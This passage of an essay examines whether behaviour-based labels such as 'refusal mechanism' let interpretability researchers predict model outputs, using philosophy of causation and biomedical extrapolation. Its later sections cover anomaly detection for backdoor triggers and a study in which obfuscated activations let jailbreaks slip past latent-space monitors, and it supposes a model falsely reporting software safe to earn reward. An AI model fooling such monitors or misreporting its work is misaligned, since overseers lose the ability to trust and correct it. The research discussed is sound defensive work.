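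Whether a cause and its effect are logically independent depends on how they are described, but causation holds between the events themselves. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, unknown to him, alerts a prowler. He says he has done one thing, described in four ways. "Alerting the prowler" mentions an effect of what he did, but "flipping the switch" describes the same action without implying anything about prowlers.

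The reply seems right, and it means a behavior-based label can refer to a real cause. If certain attention heads make a chatbot refuse, they still do so when researchers call them "the refusal mechanism".

Explanation is harder to defend than causation, because whether we have explained something does depend on how we describe the cause. Davidson's example is solubility. If "water-soluble" just means "dissolves when placed in water", it follows that a water-soluble lump placed in water dissolves. He thinks that calling the lump soluble still explains something, but that citing a crystalline structure, whose connection with dissolving we could learn only by experiment, would be far more interesting. He also thinks that desires explain better than solubility does, because we recognize a desire by more than one sign. A person who wants something may show it in her feelings and in actions other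 than the one we want to explain.

A mechanism label such as "refusal mechanism" works like "soluble" if it means whatever makes the model refuse, but more like a desire if researchers can also recognize the components by something else they do. Glennan's 1996 account required a mechanism's parts to be independent in this way, so that researchers could in principle take one out and study it in another context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this requirement is probably too strong for some short-lived parts of biochemical mechanisms.

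Davidson's reply helps much less with prediction. He accepted that no one can sharpen generalizations about reasons and actions into laws that reliably yield accurate predictions. After a man has acted, we cite *the* reason for what he did, but beforehand it was often one of several considerations, and to predict the action we'd have to know how much weight each would carry. Similarly, even in GPT-2 small, two of the heads in the circuit for choosing a name make the right answer less likely, so knowing that the name movers are active isn't enough to predict the model's output.

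A causal claim can also be true when no law links the events as the claim describes them. Many philosophers since Hume have held that if A caused B, then events like A are always followed by events like B. Davidson requires only that a law cover the two events under *some* description, which may not be the one we used. Suppose that page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane, and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe it caused. Then it is true that what the *Times* put on page 5 caused what the *Tribune* put on page 13, but this gives us no reason to expect another catastrophe after whatever event page 5 reports next Tuesday.

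Davidson thought that "hurricane" and "catastrophe" were only slightly better than the page numbers for stating laws, since the laws needed to predict the catastrophe precisely would use quite different concepts. "Refusal" may have the same defect. Developers use the word because they care about refusals, and the regularities inside a network may not correspond to that category.

So researchers need a second description of the cause to predict what a model will do on a new input. If Davidson is right about laws, the cause always has some description under which a law covers it, but researchers can't learn that description from the label "refusal mechanism".

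### Does the defining property do the causing?

Davidson's reply leaves open which *properties* of a cause bring about its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the current debate about the mind as a question of how something mental could be a cause by virtue of being mental.

The philosopher Ned Block's *Can the mind change the world?* (1990) raised this problem for properties defined by their effects. These properties are "second-order", meaning that a thing has them by having some other property that meets a condition. To be dormitive, for example, is to have some property that makes people sleep. Opium and barbiturates are both dormitive, but because of different chemistry. Block argued that a second-order property doesn't, in general, bring about the effects that define it. Opium's chemistry puts the patient to sleep, without any contribution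 from its dormitivity.

If dormitivity also caused sleep, the patient's sleep would have two complete causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins happen to shoot at the same moment. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* interprets Block as relying on the claim that such overdetermination is unacceptable.

The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. Someone who learns that she has taken a sleeping pill may become drowsy from the expectation alone, and then the pill's being dormitive plausibly does help cause her drowsiness. Attention heads aren't affected by what researchers call them, so this exception doesn't apply to "the refusal mechanism".

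Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a contest between two causes. To test whether a property matters, she first asks what would have happened without it. Suppose John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty way, and Jane is surprised and says hello back. The jauntiness matters to her surprise but not to her reply, because she would have given the same reply to his usual dour greeting.

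But properties that aren't causes can also pass this test. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. Jagbir then has the property of smiling-or-climbing-Everest. Without that property she wouldn't have been smiling, so Jake wouldn't have smiled either, but Everest has nothing to do with it. Beebee argues that properties defined by their effects pass the test spuriously too. If we count opium's dormitivity as a cause of sleep along with its chemistry, we count one cause twice.

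Such properties are also very easy to invent for any event that has already happened. Beebee notes that the pillowcases on her washing line are disposed to move exactly as they are now moving when they hang exactly this way in exactly this wind. Once the chatbot has refused request 501, anyone can likewise invent "a mechanism for refusing request 501."

Beebee distinguishes her argument from the complaint that a property defined by its effects makes those effects logically necessary. She doubts that it does, because most definitions of this kind include a "typically". Pain typically makes people wince, but she can sometimes have a blood test without wincing. Similarly, if "the refusal mechanism" means the components that typically produce refusals, someone can say that it's at work on a new input without already saying that the model will refuse. The same-mechanism inference is then no longer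 circular, but "typically" refers to some range of cases, and the new input may lie outside it.

One reply philosophers have given to these arguments is that words like "pain" refer to whatever physical state fills the role. "Dormitive virtue" would then be a name for morphine's chemistry, which does cause sleep. Beebee isn't convinced, because a different state could have filled the role. We can therefore still ask whether the state has its effects because of its physical nature or because it fills the role, and she thinks it can't be both. The reply is attractive for interpretability because researchers often use a functional label for particular heads or a particular direction. But if the label only refers to those heads or that direction, any prediction has to come from what researchers know about them.

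Woodward and others reply that to cause something is to make a difference to it. If you hadn't been in pain, you wouldn't have taken the aspirin, so your pain made a difference, even if a state of your brain was enough to move your hand. Beebee thinks this is a promising answer to the worry about two complete causes, but it doesn't answer her own argument, because smiling-or-climbing-Everest makes a difference in the same sense.

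Louise Antony replies that if people can use a word to make correct predictions and robust generalizations, then the property it expresses takes part in objective laws. Beebee responds that "hallucinogen" and "fatal" meet this standard too, since people who take hallucinogens generally hallucinate and people who have fatal accidents die. So either these properties also cause the effects that define them, or usefulness in prediction doesn't show that a property causes anything.

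In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) later asked whether a related argument by Jaegwon Kim implies that all causation above the level of fundamental physics is an illusion. If it does, then attention heads don't cause anything either, and the argument counts no more against functional labels than against any other description an interpretability researcher might use.

Block's conclusion is a problem mainly for explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and "hallucinogen" would still be a useful word even if being a hallucinogen caused nothing. Beebee holds that mental properties could still be useful, and could add to our explanations, even if they had no causal relevance.

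Different states can fill the same role, which is the bigger problem for prediction. Even if a state P₁ made the model refuse on every tested input, a different state, P₂, might make it refuse a request in another language. A researcher who knows only the role can't say in advance which state to look for.

### Does the same cause ever recur?

The inference that P₁ will make the model refuse again because it did so before relies on the principle that the same cause has the same effect. Bertrand Russell attacked this principle in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1912, also in his *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*). He first tried to state it precisely, as the claim that for every event $e_1$ there is an event $e_2$ that follows a fixed time $\tau$ later whenever $e_1$ happens.

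This principle is useful only if $e_1$ can happen more than once, so we mustn't describe it in too much detail. If striking a match had to include the exact force of the stroke, it would happen at most once. But if the description is loose, something can prevent the effect during the interval $\tau$. For example, after you put a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake could knock the machine over before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, you'd have to include in the cause the absence of earthquakes and of anything else nearby that could interfere. A cause described fully enough to guarantee its effect will almost certainly never recur. Russell therefore called the principle "utterly otiose", meaning useless.

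A neural network is an unusual case because its whole state can recur. If someone runs the same network on the same text, with no randomness in how it picks words, it will give the same answer. But this doesn't help predict its answers to new inputs, which always differ in some way from earlier ones. Researchers who say that the same mechanism is at work have to ignore some of these differences, and one of them might change the answer.

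Russell accepted that there are useful regularities. Stones break windows, and a struck match usually lights unless it is damp. He was willing to call the earlier event the cause in such cases, as long as we claim only that the later event is probable. He also pointed out that a vaguely described effect can have many different causes. For example, "a man's death" leaves out nearly everything about how he died. "The model refused" is vague in the same way, which is one reason to expect more than one state to produce refusals.

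According to Russell, the advanced sciences don't use "same cause, same effect." Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be from their current positions and velocities, even if the planets never return to exactly the same arrangement, because the same formula relates one state to another. The same-mechanism inference is more plausible if it likewise requires the relation between a component's input and output to stay the same, even when the activations differ. A name mover that copies whichever name it attends to could copy a name that appeared in none of the researchers' sentences.

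The first of two remaining difficulties is that a formula for part of the world is reliable only if the rest doesn't interfere much. Russell calls a system "practically isolated" over some period if there is reason to believe that nothing outside it will in fact push its behavior beyond a chosen margin of error. A system can be isolated in one respect but not in another. The earth is isolated enough for studying falling bodies, but not for studying tides, which depend on the moon. Russell adds that we can't prove in advance that a system is isolated. Unless we know the laws for everything around it, we infer isolation from the fact that simple regularities have held so far. The same applies to a circuit, which is a small part of a network.

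The other difficulty is that for any law that fits everything observed so far, infinitely many others fit the same observations but give different predictions. Scientists choose the simplest, but Russell regarded this as a rule of method, not a law of nature.

If we allow formulas of any complexity, there will always be one that fits. However a particle moves, its position at time $t$ is some function of $t$,

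$$x_t = f(t),$$

so it tells us nothing to say that its motion obeys a law. Russell's partial remedy was to forbid laws that mention particular times. Descriptions of mechanisms need a similar restriction. If a researcher may describe a mechanism by listing what it does on each input, she can make the description fit any behavior at all, and it will say nothing about inputs that aren't yet on the list.

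Russell also thought it better to argue directly from known cases to a new one than to go through a general principle, because the principle is less likely to be true than the single prediction. A researcher whose only evidence is 500 refusals would therefore do better to predict directly from them that the model will refuse request 501 than to rely on the claim that the refusal mechanism always produces refusals.

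## Can we know the same mechanism is at work before we know the behavior?

After a model has refused 500 requests, knowing the refusal mechanism can improve a prediction about request 501 only if researchers can tell that the mechanism is at work before they see the model refuse. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. They test drugs and poisons on animals because it would be wrong to test them on people, and then they have to decide whether what happened in rats will also happen in humans.

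### The circle in animal research

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, describe the usual reasoning from animals to humans as an argument by analogy. Rats share several properties with humans, and rats that receive some substance develop tumors, so humans who receive it probably will too. LaFollette and Shanks add that this argument supports a causal conclusion only if the shared properties are causally connected to the tumors and the two species do not differ in any causally relevant way.

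Researchers can't assume that the second condition holds just because both species perform the same function. Rats, cats, pigs and humans all get rid of phenol by attaching another molecule to it, which makes it dissolve more easily in water. Humans attach sulphate to about 80 percent of the phenol and glucuronic acid to 12 percent, while rats attach them to 45 and 40 percent. Pigs attach glucuronic acid to nearly all of it, but cats have little ability to do so. LaFollette and Shanks call the inference from shared function to shared mechanism the "modeller's functional fallacy". An interpretability researcher would commit it by concluding that a chatbot must use the same mechanism to refuse harmful requests in English and Portuguese just because it refuses them in both languages.

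So researchers need separate evidence that the mechanisms match, which is hard to get without making the animals unnecessary. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, point out that anyone with good reason to think that rats are causally similar to humans would already have to know a great deal about the mechanisms of human disease, which the rats were supposed to reveal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott, reviewing the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, asks what justifies extrapolating from rats if nobody has done the right tests on humans, and what we need the rats for if somebody has.

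Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple version. Suppose that in an experiment X causes Y by way of Z:

$$X \to Z \to Y$$

To confirm that the same mechanism exists in the target, the population we want to know about, we might have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. But then we would already know that X causes Y in the target, so the reasoning would be epistemically circular and we wouldn't have needed the experiment.

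### Comparing only some of the stages

One could try to avoid the circle by assuming that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they wouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott notes the odd consequence that the people who know least about two species would be the most entitled to extrapolate between them, because they know of the fewest differences.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. *Models and mechanisms* proposes this method for animal research and requires it to justify extrapolation even when the species differ in relevant ways, and to work with limited information about humans. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result.

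Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by molds that spoil food. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to aflatoxin, but those populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, a leading cause of liver cancer. Nobody could ethically run an experiment on people to separate the two causes, so researchers had to find another way to tell whether humans respond to aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

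The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first phase was similar in all three species, and even faster in mice, so it couldn't explain why the mice were spared. The species differed in the second phase, in which mice are extremely good at detoxifying aflatoxin and rats and humans are not. In rats, a product of this metabolism binds to the DNA of liver cells at sites that contain guanine, one of DNA's four bases. Those cells then have unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaces a guanine-cytosine pair. Researchers saw the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish. They also found these mutations in active cancer-causing genes in rats given aflatoxin, but not in untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide to humans than the mouse is.

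Human cells had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in humans may be at least as large as the effect in rats. Trott cautions that the human cells were in dishes and the rat cells were in living animals, which might account for the difference.

The method can escape the circle because a late stage carries information about the earlier ones. Khosrowi represents the process as a chain from aflatoxin exposure, C, to cancer, Y. Its last intermediate stage, E, is a bottleneck that any effect of the exposure has to pass through:

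$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

If changing C in humans changes E, then any differences between rats and humans in the steps before E don't stop C from affecting E, and researchers don't need to examine X, A, Z and B one by one. They still need the evidence from rats for the step from E to Y.

They can draw only a modest conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the theorem behind Steel's method. The theorem allows researchers to infer that aflatoxin promotes cancer in humans if two conditions hold. The different routes from aflatoxin to cancer in rats must not work against one another, and at least some humans must have a version of the mechanism that nothing disrupts. This conclusion may be enough to justify keeping aflatoxin out of food. But the chatbot's developers want it to refuse nearly every harmful request, so learning that its refusal mechanism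 promotes refusals in at least some cases wouldn't reassure them. Networks may also break the first condition, as GPT-2 small does with the two heads that push against the right name.

### How much can we learn about the target before the experiment becomes redundant?

Khosrowi thinks comparative process tracing is promising, but he doubts that it will help much in economics and public policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had already developed cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether eating the poison was a cause of the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Policy researchers usually face predictive extrapolation, in which neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target.

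For example, suppose handing out insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether it would do so in another. The nets work only if people install them properly, and in some places people fish with them instead. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, no existing statistics can show what people there would do with one. Researchers could hand out nets and watch, but that would be the intervention whose effects they were trying to predict.

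Economists often try to correct for differences between populations, and Khosrowi argues that this leads back to the circle. Suppose the effect of a policy X on an outcome Y depends on some circumstance W:

$$Y = c + bX + gWX + v$$

Here $v$ stands for everything else that affects the outcome, and each unit of X adds $b + gW$ to Y. If X is a reduction in class size, Y is students' performance and W is the quality of their teachers, researchers can measure teacher quality in a new district and recalculate the effect. But this gives the right answer only if $g$, which measures how much teacher quality alters the effect of class size, is the same in both districts. To check that by experiment, they would have to vary class sizes in the new district, and they could then measure the effect there without using the original study.

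Khosrowi's objection applies mainly to researchers who insist on using statistical records from the target. He suggests they could gather other kinds of evidence, for example by testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region or asking residents what they would do with a free net. He grants that comparative process tracing can avoid the circularity in many cases, though perhaps not all.

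The bed-net problem has a close counterpart in neural networks. Suppose a model behaves differently whenever a certain rare phrase appears, and the components responsible are inactive the rest of the time. Researchers could not learn what those components do by recording the model's activations on ordinary inputs, however many recordings they made. They could use something like the mosquito test, switching on a component artificially to see how it affects the next one, but they would have to think of testing that component.

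Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far but suggests that some extrapolation may not need process tracing at all. Guala and Steel had earlier disagreed about the US government's 1994 auction of broadcasting licenses. Economists had tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory, and the set that the government adopted worked as they expected. According to Russo, Guala had argued that the claim that a laboratory result carries over is an empirical hypothesis. Steel replied that this doesn't answer the extrapolator's circle, presumably because researchers would have to study the target to test the hypothesis.

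LaFollette and Shanks discuss a practice that seems to fit Guala's suggestion. Drug companies screen possible anti-anxiety drugs by checking whether they prevent seizures in rats, because many drugs that relieve anxiety in people also do this. The companies don't have to claim that the seizures and the anxiety have the same mechanism. LaFollette and Shanks object that a past correlation is a good guide to a new drug only if the drugs already tested are representative, and they think establishing that takes causal knowledge. Small chemical differences can matter a great deal. One form of benzopyrene causes cancer in several species, while another, with the same rings arranged differently, doesn't.

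However, random sampling can make a sample representative without any causal knowledge. If developers choose their 500 test requests at random from the requests that users will send, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often the chatbot will refuse the rest. This wouldn't help much against someone searching for a jailbreak, because that person doesn't choose requests at random. Knowing the mechanism would be most useful to developers in that case, if they could establish that it will still be at work.

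### From one model to another, or from one input to another

Trott has applied this literature to language models. He notes in his review of Steel that cognitive scientists discuss using language models as "model organisms" for the human mind, but have said much less about which inferences this would support. In his own research, he asks a similar question about the models themselves. If researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, which other models should we expect to have it?

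In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott (2025) imagines a researcher who discovers that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of noun phrases. There would be no reason to expect the same two heads to do this if the model were retrained from a different random starting point, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott therefore looks for broader claims that could carry over to other models. Neuroscientists have the same problem because every brain is unique, so they compare cells by properties such as function, connections and development. Trott proposes five similar "axes of correspondence" for circuits. The last column of the table covers a different question, whether the same component can differ on each axis between two inputs to one model.

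| Axis | What Trott compares between models | Can it differ between inputs to one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the components do the same job | Yes |
| Developmental | Whether they appear at a similar point in training | No |
| Positional | Whether they are at a similar depth in the network | No |
| Relational | Whether they interact with other components in similar ways | Yes |
| Configurational | Whether they have a similar geometry, for example in the space of possible weights | Not in weights, but possibly in activations |

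The axes help researchers compare models. For example, induction heads in different models correspond on the first four axes, which gives researchers some reason to expect them in an unexamined model. Matching mechanisms can also differ between models in a regular way. Trott found that previous-token heads emerge earlier in larger models, and that their attention to the previous token increases faster and peaks higher.

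The same-mechanism inference goes from one input to another within a single model, so several of the axes don't help. A head's position, training history and weights are the same on every input, even if the head does different things, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small do. To find out whether a component is doing the same job on a new input, researchers have to look at its function and its relations to other components, both of which can depend on the input.

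### When checking the mechanism reveals the answer

Researchers usually find out what a component is doing on an input by running the network on that input and recording the activations. The same run also produces the output, so by the time they can confirm that the refusal mechanism is at work on request 501, they can usually just read the model's answer.

Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that researchers reason badly when they focus on whether a result carries over, and proposes that they reason about the target itself, mostly without asking that question. This advice is easy to follow for a single request, since the developers can send it to the chatbot and see what happens. Medical researchers extrapolate because they can't give people poison. Interpretability researchers can run almost any input, but they can't run every input, so extrapolation is more useful to them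 when the target is a large set of inputs than when it is one input they already have.

Checking the mechanism on a single input can still be worthwhile if the output doesn't reveal what the researchers want to know. Suppose a model reviews some software and reports that it is safe. The report would look the same whether the model had examined the software or had just learned that people reward it for saying so. Researchers who look inside the model want to know what produced the report, not to predict it, so this is attributive extrapolation, the kind for which Khosrowi found Steel's method more promising.

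A check can also be useful if researchers can make it before the model has finished acting. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and an AI agent may take dozens of steps before it deletes a file or sends a payment. A monitor that reads the model's activations early could stop the model in time. In this case the researchers are making a prediction, though only about a later part of a process that has already begun.

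Steel's advice about which stages to compare applies to this sort of monitor. A monitor that checked only whether the model had marked a request as harmful would miss the jailbreaks that don't change this marking. One that checked the refusal direction, which is presumably closer to the output, would do better. But the later the check, the less there is left to predict, and a check at the very end would amount to reading the answer. Developers of a chatbot that only writes text could inspect each answer anyway before showing it to the user, so early checks matter more for actions that nobody can rehearse or undo.

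The other way to avoid the problem is to reason about many inputs without running the model on each one. If researchers can tell from a head's weights that it copies whichever name it attends to, they can predict what it will do with names they have never tried. For some small networks, researchers have proved claims about every input in a class. This approach is closest to what the chatbot's developers want, but it works only if researchers can recognize the members of the class without running the model, as they could with "sentences that contain two names, one of them twice". If they can define the class only as the inputs on which the mechanism is active, they will have to run the model on each input to find out whether it belongs.

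### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 for cases where the output doesn't reveal what matters, such as the center's example of a diamond in a vault.

Researchers start with a set of inputs they trust, such as those from periods when they know nobody tampered with the cameras. They look for an explanation of why the model predicts, on these inputs, that the diamond will appear on every camera. If the model makes the same prediction on a new input but the explanation doesn't account for it, they flag the input. They can do this without knowing what has gone wrong.

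This method requires running the model on the new input, but that isn't a problem, because the method isn't meant to predict the output. However, researchers can't directly confirm that the usual reason still goes with a diamond in the vault on inputs where nobody can check the vault. They depend on the trusted inputs for that, much as Steel's researchers depended on rats for the last step to cancer. The method could also flag many harmless inputs, because an unusual reason isn't necessarily a bad one.

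The method also fails if no feasible computation can tell the two reasons apart. Christiano considered this possibility in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using the test for primes that a few other numbers pass by coincidence. In 2024, he and three colleagues studied a related problem mathematically in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They imagined an attacker who changes a function's output on a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. A defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger. The defender can't tell just by running the function, because they don't know what the output should be.

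Christiano and his colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also proved, given certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for every function that is quick to compute, so there is probably no detector that is both efficient and completely general. This doesn't rule out a detector for the networks that ordinary training produces, which may be easier to analyze than a function an attacker has scrambled.

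Experiments on language models have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on quirky models, which make systematic errors when a particular name appears in the prompt and otherwise try to answer correctly. The detectors learned from a model's internal features on trusted examples and then had to flag examples that differed. Some did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The results are only indirect evidence about Christiano's proposal, because the detectors measured how unusual the internal features were, which is simpler than finding an explanation and checking whether it still applies.

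An attacker who knows about a detector can also try to fool it. In the 2024 study *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for attacks that would make a model misbehave while its activations looked normal. Against detectors that had learned to recognize harmful activations, they could often reduce the share of attacks caught from 100 percent to zero while 90 percent of the jailbreaks still succeeded. On a harder task, writing database code, hiding the activations made the model perform worse. Still, normal-looking activations are weaker evidence that the usual mechanism is at work when someone may have chosen the input to produce them.

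## Can causal organization identify a mechanism without mentioning its behavior?

A researcher could try to avoid the circularity by describing a mechanism only by its causal organization, meaning what each part does to which others and in what order. The description would not mention what the mechanism as a whole is for.

James Woodward's 2002 account of mechanisms suggests what such a description could look like. Each part follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and the rule keeps holding when someone intervenes on those inputs. The parts must also be modular, meaning that someone could in principle change the rule one part follows while all the others kept following theirs. For example, a mechanic can disconnect a car's brakes without changing how the engine responds to the accelerator.

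Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) suggests how to find a mechanism's parts. Simon observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of each subsystem affect one another much more strongly than they affect anything outside it. He imagined a building with good insulation between its rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to disappear. Someone could therefore find the rooms by measuring how heat flows, without knowing what the building is used for.

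### Three networks that pass the same tests

A small example shows how much this reply achieves. Take three networks whose inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each be 0 or 1. The networks use a common kind of artificial neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The unit $h$ is active only when both inputs are 1, and $g$ is active only when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. Network P outputs $h$, network Q outputs $x_1 + x_2 - h$, and network R outputs $h + g$. Suppose a researcher has tested the three networks only on (0,0) and (1,1).

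| Input | $h$ | $g$ | Output of P | Output of Q | Output of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), tested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1), tested | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0), new | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1), new | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1), with $h$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,0), with $h$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All three networks give the same answers in the tests. If the researcher identifies a mechanism only as "whatever answers 0 to (0,0) and 1 to (1,1)", she has no reason to say that P and Q have different mechanisms. But P outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, while Q outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

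She can tell P from Q without trying a new input. If she sets $h$ to 0 while the input is (1,1), P's output falls to 0 and Q's rises to 2. This shows that $h$ raises the output in P and lowers it in Q, so the two networks have different causal organizations. Once she knows the rules for Q's parts, she can work out that Q will output 1 on (1,0).

She learned that $h$ lowers Q's output by observing that output, which is the behavior. But she observed it on a tested input, under an intervention, so she didn't have to assume what Q outputs on (1,0).

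A more serious worry is that a complete list of rules for every part determines the output on every input. For a real network, that list amounts to the weights, and working out the output from the weights is just running the network. The reply is therefore useful only if a much shorter description is enough.

### Parts that stay off in every test

Network R is a harder case. Whatever the researcher does to $h$ on the tested inputs, R responds just as P does. Ablating $g$ changes nothing because $g$ is already 0 on these inputs, and for the same reason, testing which parts are relevant by changing them will miss $g$ too. She will naturally conclude that R, like P, passes $h$ to its output. If so, R should output 0 on (1,0), but it outputs 1.

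The prediction failed because a part that had been off in every test switched on. Her description of $h$ was correct, since $h$ follows the same rule on (1,0) as it did in the tests. To extrapolate from causal organization, researchers therefore also need the premise that no inactive part will switch on and affect the answer. Interventions on the parts that were active can't establish this.

Activation patching doesn't help either if the researcher patches only between tested inputs. Since $g$ is 0 on all of them, no pairing would reveal any effect of $g$.

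She could instead force $g$ to 1. On (1,1), R's output would rise to 2, while P's would stay at 1. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. You need a magnet to tell them apart, because they look, weigh and feel the same. Forcing $g$ on shows that it *can* affect R's output, but not that any real input will activate it.

She could find that out by reading $g$'s weights. They show that $g$ is active exactly when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$, so she can predict its behavior on (1,0) without running the network. This is easy with two inputs, but in a large language model, the input to a unit deep in the network depends on thousands of other units, and people usually can't tell from the unit's weights alone which texts will activate it.

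This problem also arises in networks that do something useful. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example that finds the larger of two positive numbers with three units:

$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The output is half their sum. Suppose $x_1$ was the larger number in every test. Then $Y_2$ was always 0, and a circuit without it would have reproduced every answer. But given 2 and 6, the whole network outputs 6 and the circuit outputs 4.

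### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction is the main attempt to define precisely when a short description of a network's causal organization is correct. It compares the network with a simple causal model, such as a three-step procedure. Both the network and the model are sets of variables, with a rule for how each variable gets its value from the others. The network's variables might be its individual neurons.

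Here $L$ is the network (low-level) and $H$ is the simple model (high-level). To compare them, a researcher assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable $X in $H$, along with a map $\pi_X$ that translates the group's activations into a value of $X$. Some neurons may belong to no group, and Geiger and colleagues call these "forgotten".

Together the maps give her a way to translate a whole state of the network into a state of the simple model, written $\tau$, and a way to translate interventions, written $\omega$. Let $\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)$ be the state the network ends up in under intervention $i$. The simple model is an abstraction of the network under this translation if

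$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, she can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and she will end up in the same place.

This condition doesn't refer to what the network is for. But giving the network an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so she still has to say which inputs the condition covers. This input domain is the range of $i$.

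In a simple model, $Y$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and the output equals $Y$. If the researcher matches $Y$ with $h$, network P satisfies the condition on all four inputs. Q fails it on the tested inputs, because setting $h$ to 0 on (1,1) should give 0 but gives 2. R satisfies it on the tested inputs, with $g$ among the forgotten variables, but fails once the domain includes (1,0).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious procedure is to check the first pair, check the second, and then check whether the two results agree. They built a small network by hand to follow this procedure, with four neurons to check the first pair and four others to check the second.

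To test for a match, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching done on both the network and the simple model. Suppose the input is two triangles and two squares, for which the right answer is "true". A researcher sets the neurons for the second check to the values they have on another input, where the second pair doesn't match. The same swap in the simple model changes its answer to "false". If the network's answer also changes to "false", the network passes this test.

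A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests it passes. If the two inputs in each test are always the same, this is the share of answers that agree, so the method extends behavioral testing to interventions on the network's internals. The score depends on which interventions a researcher samples, and it reflects only values that some input produces. If she draws those values from the tested inputs, a high score doesn't rule out parts that are inactive on those inputs.

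A network can also match several models that differ in detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a learning procedure that programmers can implement in many ways. Adam, one version of it, specifies a particular schedule for updating a model's parameters. A researcher who knows only that a program runs some form of gradient descent can predict less about its next step than one who knows it runs Adam. So a claim of "the same causal organization" supports predictions only at the level of detail at which someone has checked the match.

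### When every algorithm matches

Causal abstraction needs a rule about which translations are allowed. Suppose network Q carries the sum of its inputs in a unit $s$ and outputs $s - h$. Q failed the test above because the researcher treated $h$ as the relevant part, but she could instead choose the difference $s - h$, which is a direction in activation space.

If she now patches this direction from (0,0) into (1,1), leaving $s + h$ unchanged, Q's output falls from 1 to 0. The simple model that fitted P predicts the same result, and its prediction is also correct when she patches from (1,1) into (0,0). So Q now matches P's model on every tested input, although the two networks disagree on (1,0). She has cheated in a sense, since $s - h$ is just Q's output, but the definition of causal abstraction allows this choice.

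Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is very general. They studied alignment maps, which are reversible functions that express each layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers intervene on one of the new coordinates and translate the result back into ordinary activations. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store information along straight lines, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

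Sutter and colleagues showed that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce identical activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
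- The network has suitable places for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

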